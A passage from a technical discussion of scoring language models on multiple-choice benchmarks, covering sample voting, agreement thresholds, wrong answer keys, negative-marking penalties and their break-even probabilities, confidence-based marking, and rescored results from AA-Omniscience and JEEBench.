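Althoubi found no benefit from weighted voting in newer models. The study compared it with plain voting in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, with eight samples per question, and no combination showed a significant gain after correction for the number of tests. The two kinds of vote chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. Each benchmark had only 83 to 500 questions, so the study could have missed a gain of one point, but the average gain on the largest benchmark was just 0.15 points.

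High confidence can even be a sign that an answer is wrong. Althoubi combined six signals to predict whether an answer from Qwen3-8B was right. With reasoning off, a high probability for the answer's tokens raised the predicted chance that the answer was right, but with reasoning on it lowered that chance.

A separately trained scorer may do better than the model's own confidence. Ku trained a copy of a small model, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, to rate reasoning against official explanations of 209 law school test questions. On the 77-question official test, choosing the best-rated of five samples gave 49 right answers, compared with 43 for voting. The scorer picked the right answer on nine questions that voting got wrong, but missed three that voting got right.

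All these methods need at least one sample with the right answer. If all eight samples give the answer B, B has all the weight whatever the confidence scores are.

### Rewriting part of the reasoning

Prefix consistency, the method of Iwase and colleagues, cuts each sample's reasoning partway through, has the model rewrite the rest, and gives more weight to answers that reappear. Suppose five samples give B and three give C, but only two of the five Bs reappear while all three Cs do. Under a simplified rule that counts only answers that reappear, C would win three votes to two.

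Rewriting the end of each sample and giving extra weight to those whose answer reappears can let a correct minority answer win, if right answers reappear more often than wrong ones. It is less likely to help when the mistake comes before the cut, because the model then continues from the same faulty reasoning. A deep misconception would probably also reappear in the rewritten part. When all the original samples agree, weighting some more heavily cannot change the winner, but a rewrite that ends in a different answer could be a reason to skip the question.

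### Changing the answer options

Samples can also agree because the model favours a position in the list. To test for this, the evaluator can shuffle the options for each sample and count votes by the text of the option instead of its letter. Suppose a model always picks B on a question with four options. If the order is fixed, all eight samples would agree. If the order is shuffled so that each option is B in two of the eight samples, the votes would split 2–2–2–2, and any reasonable threshold would reject the answer.

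How much option order matters depends on the model and the test. In a control experiment in Ding's study of GPT-4.1 models, shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, according to Althoubi. On the 1,037 older law school questions, Ku found almost no effect on the strongest models, and shuffling changed whether GPT-5 was right on only five questions. The two small models' results changed on 25% to 30% of questions, but about as often for the better as for the worse, as random variation would produce.

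Shuffling the options needs no extra samples, so it is worth doing by default. It doesn't help when the model has learned something false, because the model will choose the same wrong option wherever it appears. Some questions also need a fixed order, such as those with the option "both A and B".

### Adding other models

A second model can expose a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Yang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, found that models with similar accuracy still disagree on many MMLU-Pro and GPQA questions, so a second model may expose some mistakes. But when models are wrong together, they often choose the same wrong answer. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on MMStar, a test of questions about images. When two models got the same question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to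 27% by chance.

Using models from different companies may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.78 between the errors of a Qwen model and a Gemma model, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete overlap. When a Gemma model replaced a Qwen model as the checker, correct verdicts rose from 156 to 164, a difference that chance could explain.

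Votes from other models can't count towards a score meant to measure one model, because the score would then measure the group. Other models are more useful for finding questions that people should check.

### When the answer key is wrong

Sometimes the samples agree on the right answer and the answer key is wrong. In a preprint of December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder compared 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that all 12 models gave the same answer on 69 questions, and it differed from the key.

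The key was wrong on 63 of these questions, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63. One of the other two had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option on the second. MMLU-Redux, which *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) introduced, had already dealt with 34 of the 63 errors, and Yue and Vance found the other 29.

One question asks how importing an entertainment system made in China affects US net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both fall, but all 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models gave the standard economics answer, because GDP counts only domestic production.

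Errors in the answer key lower a model's score more under negative marking. A correct answer that should earn 1 mark instead incurs the penalty when the key is wrong. On the 61 questions where the models were right and the key was wrong, the errors would lower each model's score by 61 marks without a penalty, 81 with a penalty of one third and 122 (2.3% of the marks on the test) with a penalty of 1. A model whose samples disagreed would skip these questions and score zero with either key, so a wrong key can put it ahead of a model that consistently answers correctly.

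A threshold gives no protection when the answer key is wrong, because the right answer passes it easily and is then marked wrong. Evaluators also use labelled questions to set a threshold, and wrong keys in those questions make unanimous answers look less reliable than they are. The difference could be large for a strong model with few real errors.

Agreement on an answer that differs from the key is a good reason to check the question, but it does not prove that the key is wrong. On harder tests, the models may well share a mistake. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) makes the same point about questions where all seven of its runs agreed on an option other than the key's. The researchers checked three disputed GPQA Diamond questions by hand and found independent evidence that the key was wrong in only one.

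*From Small to Large* (2026) describes a more careful review. Twelve models all missed 107 medical questions, and on 94 of these at least eight chose the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 then audited the answer keys without seeing any model's answers. These questions were mixed with others, including some that every model had got right. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, checked each objection. The objection stood on 59 of the 94 questions, so the models probably shared a mistake on the other 35. An AI auditor may share the tested models' misconceptions, so human experts should make the final decision.

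Across the whole audit, removing the 125 questions with doubtful keys raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed the models' ranking. Evaluators should make such corrections for all models at once, drop any question that the experts can't settle, and report the scores before and after.

They should also have experts check a random sample of the questions on which the models match the key. Otherwise, corrections will tend to raise the models' scores, while wrong keys that match a model's mistakes stay in the test. Looking only for unanimous disagreement with the key also misses many errors. In the MMLU comparison, all 12 models agreed against the key on only 34 of the 85 questions whose keys MMLU-Redux had already corrected.

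## Choosing the penalty for a wrong answer

The penalty sets the break-even probability. An evaluator who uses an agreement threshold to decide which questions to skip needs to know this probability, because counting answers with a lower chance of being correct loses marks on average.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 mark, a wrong one loses L marks and a blank scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L marks on average. That is more than a blank earns when p(1 + L) is greater than L, so answering pays when

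p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, which is 50% when the penalty is 1 mark. At that penalty, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 marks on average, and one with a 40% chance loses 0.2.

If a correct answer earns more than 1 mark, the penalty L is the marks lost for a wrong answer divided by the marks earned for a correct one. Single-answer questions in JEE Advanced give +3 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so L is 1/3.

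| Marks for right and wrong answers | Penalty | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and 0 | 0 | 0% |
| +4 and −1 | 1/4 | 20% |
| +3 and −1 | 1/3 | 25% |
| +1 and −1 | 1 | 50% |
| +1 and −3 | 3 | 75% |
| +1 and −9 | 9 | 90% |

The penalty rises steeply at high break-even probabilities. Raising the break-even probability from 50% to 75% triples the penalty, and raising it from 75% to 90% triples the penalty again.

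A penalty changes the ranking of models only if some questions go unanswered. If a wrong answer loses L points, a model that answers every question with accuracy a scores an average of (1 + L)a − L per question, so a more accurate model always scores higher. This may be why *Check The Scoreboard*, which compared scoring rules on 31 models, found that negative marking and plain accuracy ranked them similarly.

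### The correction for guessing

The classic penalty for a question with k options is 1/(k − 1), which is one third for four options and one quarter for five. The break-even probability is then 1/k, the chance that a blind guess is right, so blind guessing earns nothing on average.

Educators call this rule the correction for guessing because it also estimates how many answers a candidate knew. Suppose a candidate gets 70 of 100 four-option questions right and 30 wrong. If all the wrong answers were blind guesses, about 10 of the right ones were probably lucky guesses, since a blind guess is wrong three times as often as it is right. The rule deducts ⅓ of a mark for each of the 30 wrong answers, or 10 marks in total, which leaves an estimate of 60 known answers.

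The correction cancels the gain from blind guessing only on average. About 15% of candidates who guessed blindly on 100 four-option questions would still gain more than 6 marks. Candidates with partial knowledge also still gain by guessing. A candidate who can rule out one of four options and guesses among the other three earns ⅓ − ⅔ × ⅓ = 1/9 of a mark on average. This is why the advice Frary describes is to omit a question only when the guess would be blind.

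*Check The Scoreboard* traces number-right scoring to 1916 and the complaint that it encourages guessing to 1936. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists several large exams that penalise wrong answers or give equivalent credit for blanks, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams and the AMC, a series of US maths contests. The SAT, AP and GRE used to do the same.

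### Knowledge and willingness to take risks

The main objection to negative marking in education is that it also measures willingness to take risks. Suppose a wrong answer loses ⅓ of a mark, and two students with the same knowledge each know the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and can narrow the other 40 down to two options. The student who leaves those 40 blank scores 60. The student who guesses on them gains 40 × (½ − ½ × ⅓) = 13.3 marks on average, for an expected score of 73.3.

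With a penalty of 1, a guess between two options would earn nothing on average. But a student who was 60% sure of an answer would still score lower on average by leaving it blank than by giving it.

Penalties can also make exam candidates more anxious, which *Check The Scoreboard* gives as a reason schools have been slow to adopt alternatives to number-right scoring. It points out that this objection does not apply to language models, because they do not have test anxiety.

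The objection about risk applies when the test-taker chooses which questions to leave blank. With an agreement threshold, the evaluator chooses, so the model's own caution doesn't affect the score. A model can still lose marks under a strict threshold if its answers vary between samples but the most common one is usually right, just as a cautious student loses marks by leaving questions blank.

If the model decides when to abstain, the objection applies in full, since two models with the same knowledge can get different scores. But this is less clearly unfair for models than for students. A student's willingness to guess has little to do with what an exam is meant to test, whereas how readily a model answers when it is likely to be wrong matters a great deal to its users. The evaluator should report how many answers were right, wrong and missing alongside the score, so that readers can distinguish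 caution from lack of knowledge.

Another weakness of the correction is that it assumes wrong answers are blind guesses. This is probably a worse problem for models than for students, because models often give the same wrong answer in sample after sample. A model with a firm misconception gains few marks by luck, so the correction subtracts too much. The score is still a valid total under the stated rule, but it is a poor estimate of how many answers the model knew.

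### Stating the confidence target in the prompt

Students know the marking scheme before they start a test, but a model may not, because evaluators have usually applied penalties only when scoring the answers. Kalai and colleagues propose adding the rule to each question. The prompt includes a confidence target t and an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. The model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

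Solving the break-even formula L/(1 + L) = t for L gives the penalty L = t/(1 − t). A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. A target of 0 gives no penalty, and the tester can ask for the model's best guess in the prompt.

The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but the formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3. An evaluator who used 2 would give the model conflicting instructions, because the break-even probability would be only 67%. An answer with a 70% chance of being right would earn 0.7 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 marks on average, which a model would miss if it followed the instruction to abstain below 75%.

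Kalai and colleagues would ideally match the penalty to the harm a mistake would do, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. Stating the penalty avoids the need to agree on one correct value. Even an arbitrary penalty, if stated, gives every model the same clear task, and one model could be the best at every penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a model that suits a low one may do badly under a high one, and its developer can reasonably complain about not being told the rule.

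They also want these instructions in the benchmarks that developers already use, not just in special tests of hallucination (plausible but false output). Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing false statements. If developers choose models by their scores on these popular benchmarks, a separate test that rewards abstaining may have little influence.

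### Credit for abstaining

The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April. It calls a question with a stated marking scheme an "open rubric" question and uses penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, which corrects the earlier penalty for a target of 0.75. It credits the general idea of penalising errors to earlier work, including a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. It adds stating the rule to the model and using it in existing tests.

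In the main form of the rule, a correct answer still earns 1, but abstaining now earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. An answer with probability p of being correct therefore earns p on average, so answering scores higher on average than abstaining when p is greater than t, as before.

The two rules differ only in scale. If you subtract t from each score and divide by 1 − t, 1 stays 1, t becomes 0, and 0 becomes −t/(1 − t). The table shows three invented sets of results on 100 questions with a target of 0.75.

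| Right | Wrong | Abstained | Total with credit for abstaining | Total with penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 30 | 82.5 | 30 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 0 |
| 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |

Models rank in the same order under both rules, but their totals can look very different. A model that never answers scores 75 out of 100 if abstaining earns credit and 0 if it doesn't. With credit for abstaining, readers need to know t to tell whether 75 is a good score.

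Kalai and colleagues chose the new form for their experiments because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, it is clear that a model should answer only if it has a better than 75% chance of being right. A small comparison suggested that models perform similarly with either wording.

They acknowledge that stating the rule makes the test less like ordinary use, where people rarely say how confident an answer should be. Sorting every response into right, wrong or abstained also ignores how serious a mistake is and whether the model expressed doubt.

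### Confidence-based marking

In confidence-based marking, the model gives an answer and one of three confidence levels, instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. *Check The Scoreboard* takes its version from work by the educator Tony Gardner-Medwin.

| Confidence level | Right | Wrong | Average marks if the chance of being right is p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | +1 | 0 | p |
| 2 (medium) | +2 | −2 | 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 |
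| 3 (high) | +3 | −6 | 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6 |

The best level is the one with the highest average score. Levels 1 and 2 have the same average when p = 4p − 2, which gives p = 2/3. Levels 2 and 3 have the same average when 4p − 2 = 9p − 6, which gives p = 0.8. A test-taker should therefore choose level 1 when p is below 67%, level 2 when it is between 67% and 80%, and level 3 when it is above 80%.

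These switching points are higher than those the break-even formula gives. Level 2 has equal gains and losses, so on average it earns more than a blank once p passes 50%. But the alternative to level 2 is level 1, which also earns marks and cannot lose any. At p = 0.6, level 2 earns 0.4 marks on average and level 1 earns 0.6.

This scheme gives test-takers a reason to label their guesses honestly, but it doesn't discourage guessing, because level 1 has no penalty. On average, a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a mark at level 1, but loses 1 mark at level 2 and 3.75 at level 3.

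An evaluator can also choose the level from the agreement share, provided they first check how often answers with that share are right. In the earlier example with 200 labelled questions, answers with a share of 0.8 were right 68% of the time. These answers belong at level 2, where they earn 0.72 marks on average. An evaluator who assumed that a share of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of being right would expect the same average mark at levels 2 and 3, and could choose level 3, where these answers earn only 0.12 marks on average.

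### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a current benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers. It tests factual knowledge with short written answers instead of lettered options, so a blind guess is much less likely to be right than on a multiple-choice test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering.

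The models have no search tools. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of responses in these four groups, the score is

100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a).

A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the break-even probability is 50%. Partially correct answers count the same as abstentions. An instruction to answer when "confident" doesn't specify the 50% threshold. Under the Kalai proposal, the instructions would state the marks and tell the model to abstain if its confidence is below 50%.

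Scores were low at first. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1, which removes questions that had become too easy or were already public, adds new ones and corrects others. Models score an average of 2 points lower on the new version. According to Artificial Analysis' description of its methods, it has 3,000 questions and each model answers each question once, so agreement between samples can't be measured.

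Artificial Analysis now calls the score the net score on its results page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong responses among those that were not fully correct, i/(p + i + a), so it falls when a model abstains instead of guessing. The lowest rates are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

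Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first, with a published net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that about 59% of its answers were correct and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 ranks third, with a published net score of 46 and an accuracy of 68%, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher because it made far fewer mistakes, although it gave fewer correct answers.

Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucinations (1 minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%, and does not use the net score directly. Under this rule, the penalty for a wrong answer is larger for an accurate model than for an inaccurate one, because the accurate model's hallucination rate divides its wrong answers by a smaller number of responses.

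### Setting the penalty from the cost of an error

If the evaluator knows how people will use the model, they can calculate the penalty. Suppose a right answer saves B minutes of someone's time, a wrong one costs C minutes and a missing one costs D minutes. Compared with a missing answer, a right one gains B + D minutes and a wrong one loses C − D, so the penalty is

L = (C − D)/(B + D).

For example, suppose a right answer saves a support worker 5 minutes and a wrong one takes 45 minutes to fix. If an unanswered question takes no time, the penalty is 45/5 = 9 and the break-even probability is 90%. If the worker spends 5 minutes looking at each unanswered question before passing it on, the penalty falls to (45 − 5)/(5 + 5) = 4 and the break-even probability to 80%. This time is easy to overlook, and ignoring it makes the penalty too high.

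Wrong answers on the same test can differ greatly in how much harm they would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up meaning for an acronym with a false capacity limit for a lift. If some questions are clearly more dangerous to get wrong, the evaluator could give them a higher penalty, as long as they decide this before seeing the results.

On a multiple-choice test with k options per question, the penalty should normally be at least 1/(k − 1), since anything lower rewards blind guessing. Very high penalties make scores noisier. If a model answers 100 questions with a 90% chance of being right on each, its total has a standard error of 6 marks with a penalty of 1 and 30 marks with a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 9, its expected total is zero, so a few lucky or unlucky answers decide whether it appears to do better than leaving every question blank.

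### Reporting several penalties

A general benchmark has no single measure of how bad a wrong answer is, and the choice of penalty can decide which model comes first. The table shows rescored AA-Omniscience results for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1, based on the approximate shares of right and wrong answers calculated above.

| Penalty | Break-even probability | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
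|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 59 | 68 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 57 | 61 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 is ahead until the penalty reaches about one half, and Gemini 4 Carbon is ahead after that. Either result would be misleading on its own. The table assumes that the models would give the same answers under every penalty, but they might abstain more if the prompt stated a higher penalty.

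For a multiple-choice test, 0, 1/(k − 1), 1, 3 and 9 are reasonable penalties to use. The evaluator should name one of them as the main penalty before scoring, so that they can't pick whichever favours a particular model. If the evaluator decides which questions to skip, they can rescore the same stored samples for every penalty, with a suitable agreement threshold for each. In the example with 200 labelled questions, it is best to count every top answer when the penalty is one third, and only unanimous answers when it is 3. When it is 9, it is best to count none, because even the unanimous answers were right only 88% of the time. If the model decides when to abstain and the prompt states the marks, each penalty needs a separate run.

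It is also possible to average over all the penalties. On November 8, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted such a measure, the Decision Score, for its index of decision models, which choose from fixed options and give a probability for each. If p is the probability the model gives its chosen answer, and c is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, Artificial Analysis gives the score for a question as

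50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²).

With p = 0.8, a right answer scores 98 and a wrong one 18. With p = 0.5, the scores are 87.5 and 37.5.

The formula follows from the rule that gives credit t for abstaining. The model answers and earns c when the target t is below p, and abstains and earns t when the target is above p. Averaging over all targets from 0 to 1 gives cp + (1 − p²)/2, and multiplying by 100 gives the Decision Score. An evaluator could calculate the score for other models with a recalibrated agreement share as p.

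The average gives equal weight to equal ranges of t, so penalties from 0 to 1 count for half the score and penalties above 9 for only a tenth. For uses where mistakes have very serious consequences, the score at a suitably high penalty is more informative.

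## Working out what skipping does to the score

Once the evaluator has chosen a penalty, they can calculate whether an agreement threshold raises or lowers the score. They only need to count the right and wrong top answers among the questions that the threshold would skip.

### When skipping raises the score

Suppose a threshold skips n questions, and the model's top answer is right on a fraction a of them. If each wrong answer loses L marks, counting those answers would add n × (a − (1 − a)L) marks, and skipping them adds nothing. Skipping therefore raises the score only if a is below the break-even probability, L/(1 + L).

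Under number-right scoring, L is 0 and so is the break-even probability. No group can have an accuracy below 0%, so skipping never helps.

The table applies four thresholds to the earlier example of 200 labelled questions with five samples each. The last four columns give the total marks at different penalties.

| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Skipped | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1/3 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
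|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (count everything) | 145 | 55 | 0 | 145 | 126.7 | 90 | −20 |
| 0.6 | 137 | 43 | 20 | 137 | 122.7 | 94 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 122 | 28 | 50 | 122 | 112.7 | 94 | 38 |
| 1.0 | 88 | 12 | 100 | 88 | 84 | 76 | 52 |

With a penalty of 1, thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8 give the same total, because the model was right on exactly half of the questions with a share of 0.6.

The evaluator should decide whether to skip a group of answers based on that group's accuracy, not on the average over every answer that passes the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, 122 of the 150 counted answers are right, or 81%, which is above the break-even probability of 75% for a penalty of 3. But the 50 answers with a share of exactly 0.8 are right only 68% of the time, and skipping them raises the total from 38 to 52.

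Skipping can add at most L marks per wrong answer, and only a perfect filter, which skips every wrong answer and keeps every right one, would gain that much. If a model gets 95 of 100 questions right, the most it can gain is 1.7 marks when the penalty is one third and 5 when it is 1. Real filters gain less because they also discard right answers.

### Why the correction for guessing gives no reason to skip

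If each question has k options and a wrong answer carries the classic penalty of 1/(k − 1), skipping never raises the expected score when the agreement share is calibrated.

To prove this, suppose all n samples give a valid answer. The votes for the k options then add up to n, so the average option gets n/k votes. The most common answer gets at least the average, so its share is at least 1/k. The break-even probability at this penalty is

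(1/(k − 1)) / (1 + 1/(k − 1)) = 1/k.

If the share is calibrated, top answers with a share of s are right a fraction s of the time. The top answer's share is never below 1/k, so no group of questions has an accuracy below the break-even probability, and skipping cannot raise the expected score.

For example, the most even split of eight samples among four options is 2–2–2–2. A calibrated top answer would then be right a quarter of the time and earn nothing on average, the same as a blank. With a 3–2–2–1 split, it would earn 0.375 − 0.625 × ⅓, or about 0.17 marks. An evaluator who skipped that question because most of the samples disagreed with the top answer would score lower on average.

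The proof holds only if every vote is valid. If seven of eight outputs are invalid and the evaluator still counts them in the total, the eighth answer has a share of 0.125, which is below one quarter. Skipping that question would be right if the share were calibrated.

Deciding when to skip also requires calibration, and many models are overconfident. But skipping helps an overconfident model only if its top answers in some group are right less often than blind guesses, and in the example with 200 questions even the lowest group was right 40% of the time. BioMistral-7B came close in the 9-of-10 study. Its consistent answers on MedQA, which has five options, were right 20% of the time at temperature 1.0, the break-even probability for a penalty of one quarter.

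Higher penalties give a reason to skip. If the share is calibrated, the best threshold is the break-even probability, which is one half for a penalty of 1 and three quarters for a penalty of 3. Otherwise, the evaluator has to use each group's accuracy on labelled questions.

### Rescoring a model from the 9-of-10 study

Pinhanez and colleagues published enough detail to test the rule on real results. They call a model SURE of a question if at least nine of its ten answers match. At temperature 1.0 on MMLU-Redux, Llama-3-8B-instruct was SURE and right on 43% of the questions, SURE and wrong on 7%, UNSURE and right on 21%, and UNSURE and wrong on 29%. The table gives the model's marks per 100 questions.

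| Penalty | Break-even probability | Every top answer counted | UNSURE questions skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 64 | 43 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 52 | 40.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 28 | 36 |
| 3 | 75% | −44 | 22 |
| 9 | 90% | −260 | −20 |

With a penalty of one third of a mark per wrong answer, counting every answer gives 64 − 36 × ⅓ = 52 marks, and skipping the UNSURE questions gives 43 − 7 × ⅓ = 40.7. With a penalty of 1 mark, skipping raises the score from 28 to 36.

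The model was right on 21 of the 50 UNSURE questions, or 42%. Skipping them raises the score once the penalty exceeds 21/29, or about 0.72, because the break-even probability is then above 42%. The SURE answers were right 86% of the time, so counting them raises the score until the penalty reaches 43/7, or about 6.1. Above that, leaving the whole test blank would score higher.

The true crossover is probably a little lower than 0.72. Pinhanez and colleagues counted an UNSURE question as right if the correct answer was among the most common ones, so a 5–5 tie between B and C counted as right whether the key was B or C. An evaluator who has to choose one letter would get only about half of those ties right. If four of the 21 right answers were two-way ties, the model would get 19 right and 31 wrong, and the crossover would fall to 0.61. The published percentages are also rounded to whole numbers,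 which alone could put the crossover anywhere from 0.69 to 0.75.

Ties matter even more for Llama-3-8B, the version without instruction tuning. At the same temperature, it was SURE of only 11% of the questions. Out of every 100 questions in the test, it got 47 right and 43 wrong without being SURE. With a penalty of 1, skipping these questions would therefore lower its score from 13 to 9. If the tie rule had turned three of those 47 from wrong to right, the true effect of skipping would be a small gain.

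The threshold hardly changes the larger models' scores. With a penalty of 1, skipping the UNSURE questions raises Llama-3.3-70B's score from 60 to 62 and Qwen2.5-72B-instruct's from 66 to 67.

### JEEBench

Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023), in *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, tested an agreement threshold with the marking scheme of JEE Advanced, an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their benchmark, JEEBench, has 515 questions from the 2016 to 2023 exams. It leaves out questions with diagrams, which made up about 40% of the exams.

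On the exam's 110 questions with a single correct option, a right answer earns 3 marks and a wrong one loses 1. On the 186 questions that can have several correct options, choosing exactly the right set earns 4 marks. An incomplete answer with no wrong options earns 1 mark for each correct option chosen, and an answer with any wrong option loses 2. The multiple-choice questions are therefore worth 110 × 3 + 186 × 4 = 1,074 marks. The other 219 questions require a numerical answer, and Arora and colleagues assumed no penalty for those.

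They first tried a prompt that listed the marks for each question and told GPT-4 it could skip the question if unsure.

| Prompt | Marks earned | Marks lost | Total out of 1,074 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking scheme not stated | 489 | 181 | 308 |
| Marking scheme stated | 404 | 206 | 198 |

The total fell by 110 marks. GPT-4 lost more marks for wrong answers than before, so the longer prompt must have made some of its answers worse. Leaving out some questions and answering the rest as before could not have increased that loss, so too much caution can't explain the whole drop. Arora and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could not decide effectively when to leave a question out, so they used a threshold to decide for it.

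They drew eight samples per question at a temperature above zero and calculated the share of samples that chose each option, instead of the share that gave each complete answer. For example, if four outputs are AB, B, AC and one with no usable answer, A and B each get 2/4, C gets 1/4 and D gets 0. The unusable output counts toward the total but adds no votes.

These shares were fairly well calibrated. Arora and colleagues grouped the options by share and compared each group's average share with how often its options were correct. The average gap was 0.098 and the largest was 0.136. GPT-4 was slightly overconfident at high shares and slightly underconfident at low and medium ones.

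They used the questions from 2016 to 2021 to choose a threshold for each kind of multiple-choice question. The best threshold for single-answer questions was 0.125. One vote in eight meets that threshold, so GPT-4 skipped a question only if all eight outputs were unusable. This fits the proof above. These questions have four options, and a wrong answer loses one third of the marks that a right answer earns, so a model with well-calibrated vote shares has little or nothing to gain from skipping.

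For questions with several correct options, Arora and colleagues found by trial that the best threshold was 0.75. It applies to each option separately, so it usually drops some options from an answer instead of leaving the question blank. Suppose the model is certain that A is correct and that C and D are wrong, and B has a probability p of being correct. Answering AB earns 4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2 marks on average. Answering A alone earns 4 marks if B is wrong and 1 if B is correct, or 4 − 3p on average. Including B is better only when p is above two thirds. With eight samples, the lowest possible share above two thirds is 6/8, or 0.75.

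They then applied the two thresholds to the questions from 2022 and 2023.

| Method | Marks earned | Marks lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 109 | 43 | 66 |
| Vote of eight samples | 118 | 49 | 69 |
| Vote of eight samples with thresholds | 111 | 39 | 72 |

The thresholds lost 7 marks and saved 10, a net gain of 3 marks, or 4.3%. This is very little evidence that they work. The score on one question with several correct options can vary by 6 marks, from −2 to +4, so a single different answer could have erased the gain.

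Arora and colleagues give no uncertainty interval, but the table allows a rough estimate. The single-answer threshold skipped almost no questions, so the 10 marks saved must come from giving a wrong option on about five fewer multiple-answer questions. Each of those questions raised the total by at least 2 marks. They alone give the 3-mark gain a standard error of about √(5 × 2²) = 4.5 marks, and the questions on which the threshold lost marks would add to it. The true effect could easily be zero or negative.

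The calibration results and the choice of thresholds are more useful than the final gain, because both are what the marking scheme would lead us to expect. Voting had opposite effects on the two kinds of question. Under a separate scoring rule with no penalty, it raised GPT-4's accuracy on single-answer questions from 47.3% to 61.8%. On questions with several correct options, where voting included any option with at least half the votes, the average credit fell from 0.448 to 0.410. One half was probably too low a threshold for those questions even without a penalty, since an answer that included a wrong option still lost all partial credit.

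With the thresholds, GPT-4 scored 49 of the 229 marks on the 2023 questions without diagrams. Arora and colleagues scaled this up to 77 out of 360 for the full exam, which would have put GPT-4 between the 80th and 90th percentiles of human candidates. The estimate assumes that GPT-4 would have done equally well on the questions with diagrams.

### Scores on the exam since then

Two years later, models scored close to full marks. ByteDance's *Introduction to Techniques Used in Seed1.6* (2025) describes a test on JEE Advanced in which models received the questions as images, answered each one five times and lost marks for wrong answers under the official rules. Outlook Business' *Google's Gemini is IIT JEE Topper, Chinese AI Model Gets 4th Rank* lists the scores on the 2025 exam as 336.2 out of 360 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 314.4 for Claude Opus 4 and 308.4 for OpenAI's o4-mini-high. The best human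 candidate scored 332.

A threshold can add little at that level. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about 24 marks, but most of those were marks it would have earned for right answers, which skipping can't recover. A wrong answer to a single-answer question scores 4 marks less than a right one, and skipping recovers only 1 of them. On questions with several correct options, skipping recovers 2 marks out of 6. Even a perfect filter could therefore have added at most about 8 marks.

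Differences in test set-up can affect the score far more than that. In Mukherjee and Ghosh's test, which also used images of the 2025 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 254 marks without a threshold and 285 with one. Its scores without a threshold differ by 82 marks between the two tests, much more than any gain from skipping in either. The tests may have used different model settings, image quality or extraction rules, but neither account gives enough detail to explain the gap.

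These are all 2025 models, and stronger ones have come out since. In the first paper of the 2026 exam, a wrong option on a question with several correct options now loses 1 mark instead of 2 (JEE (Advanced), 2026). In the earlier example with options A and B, this lowers the break-even probability for including B from two thirds to five eighths. With eight samples and calibrated shares, the threshold of six votes still works, because including an option with exactly five votes would only break even.

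### The coverage-accuracy curve

A coverage-accuracy curve shows the effect of every possible threshold, and the evaluator doesn't need to choose a penalty to draw it. For each threshold, the evaluator plots coverage against the accuracy of the counted answers. The example with 200 questions gives four points on the curve.

| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy of counted answers |
|---|---|---|
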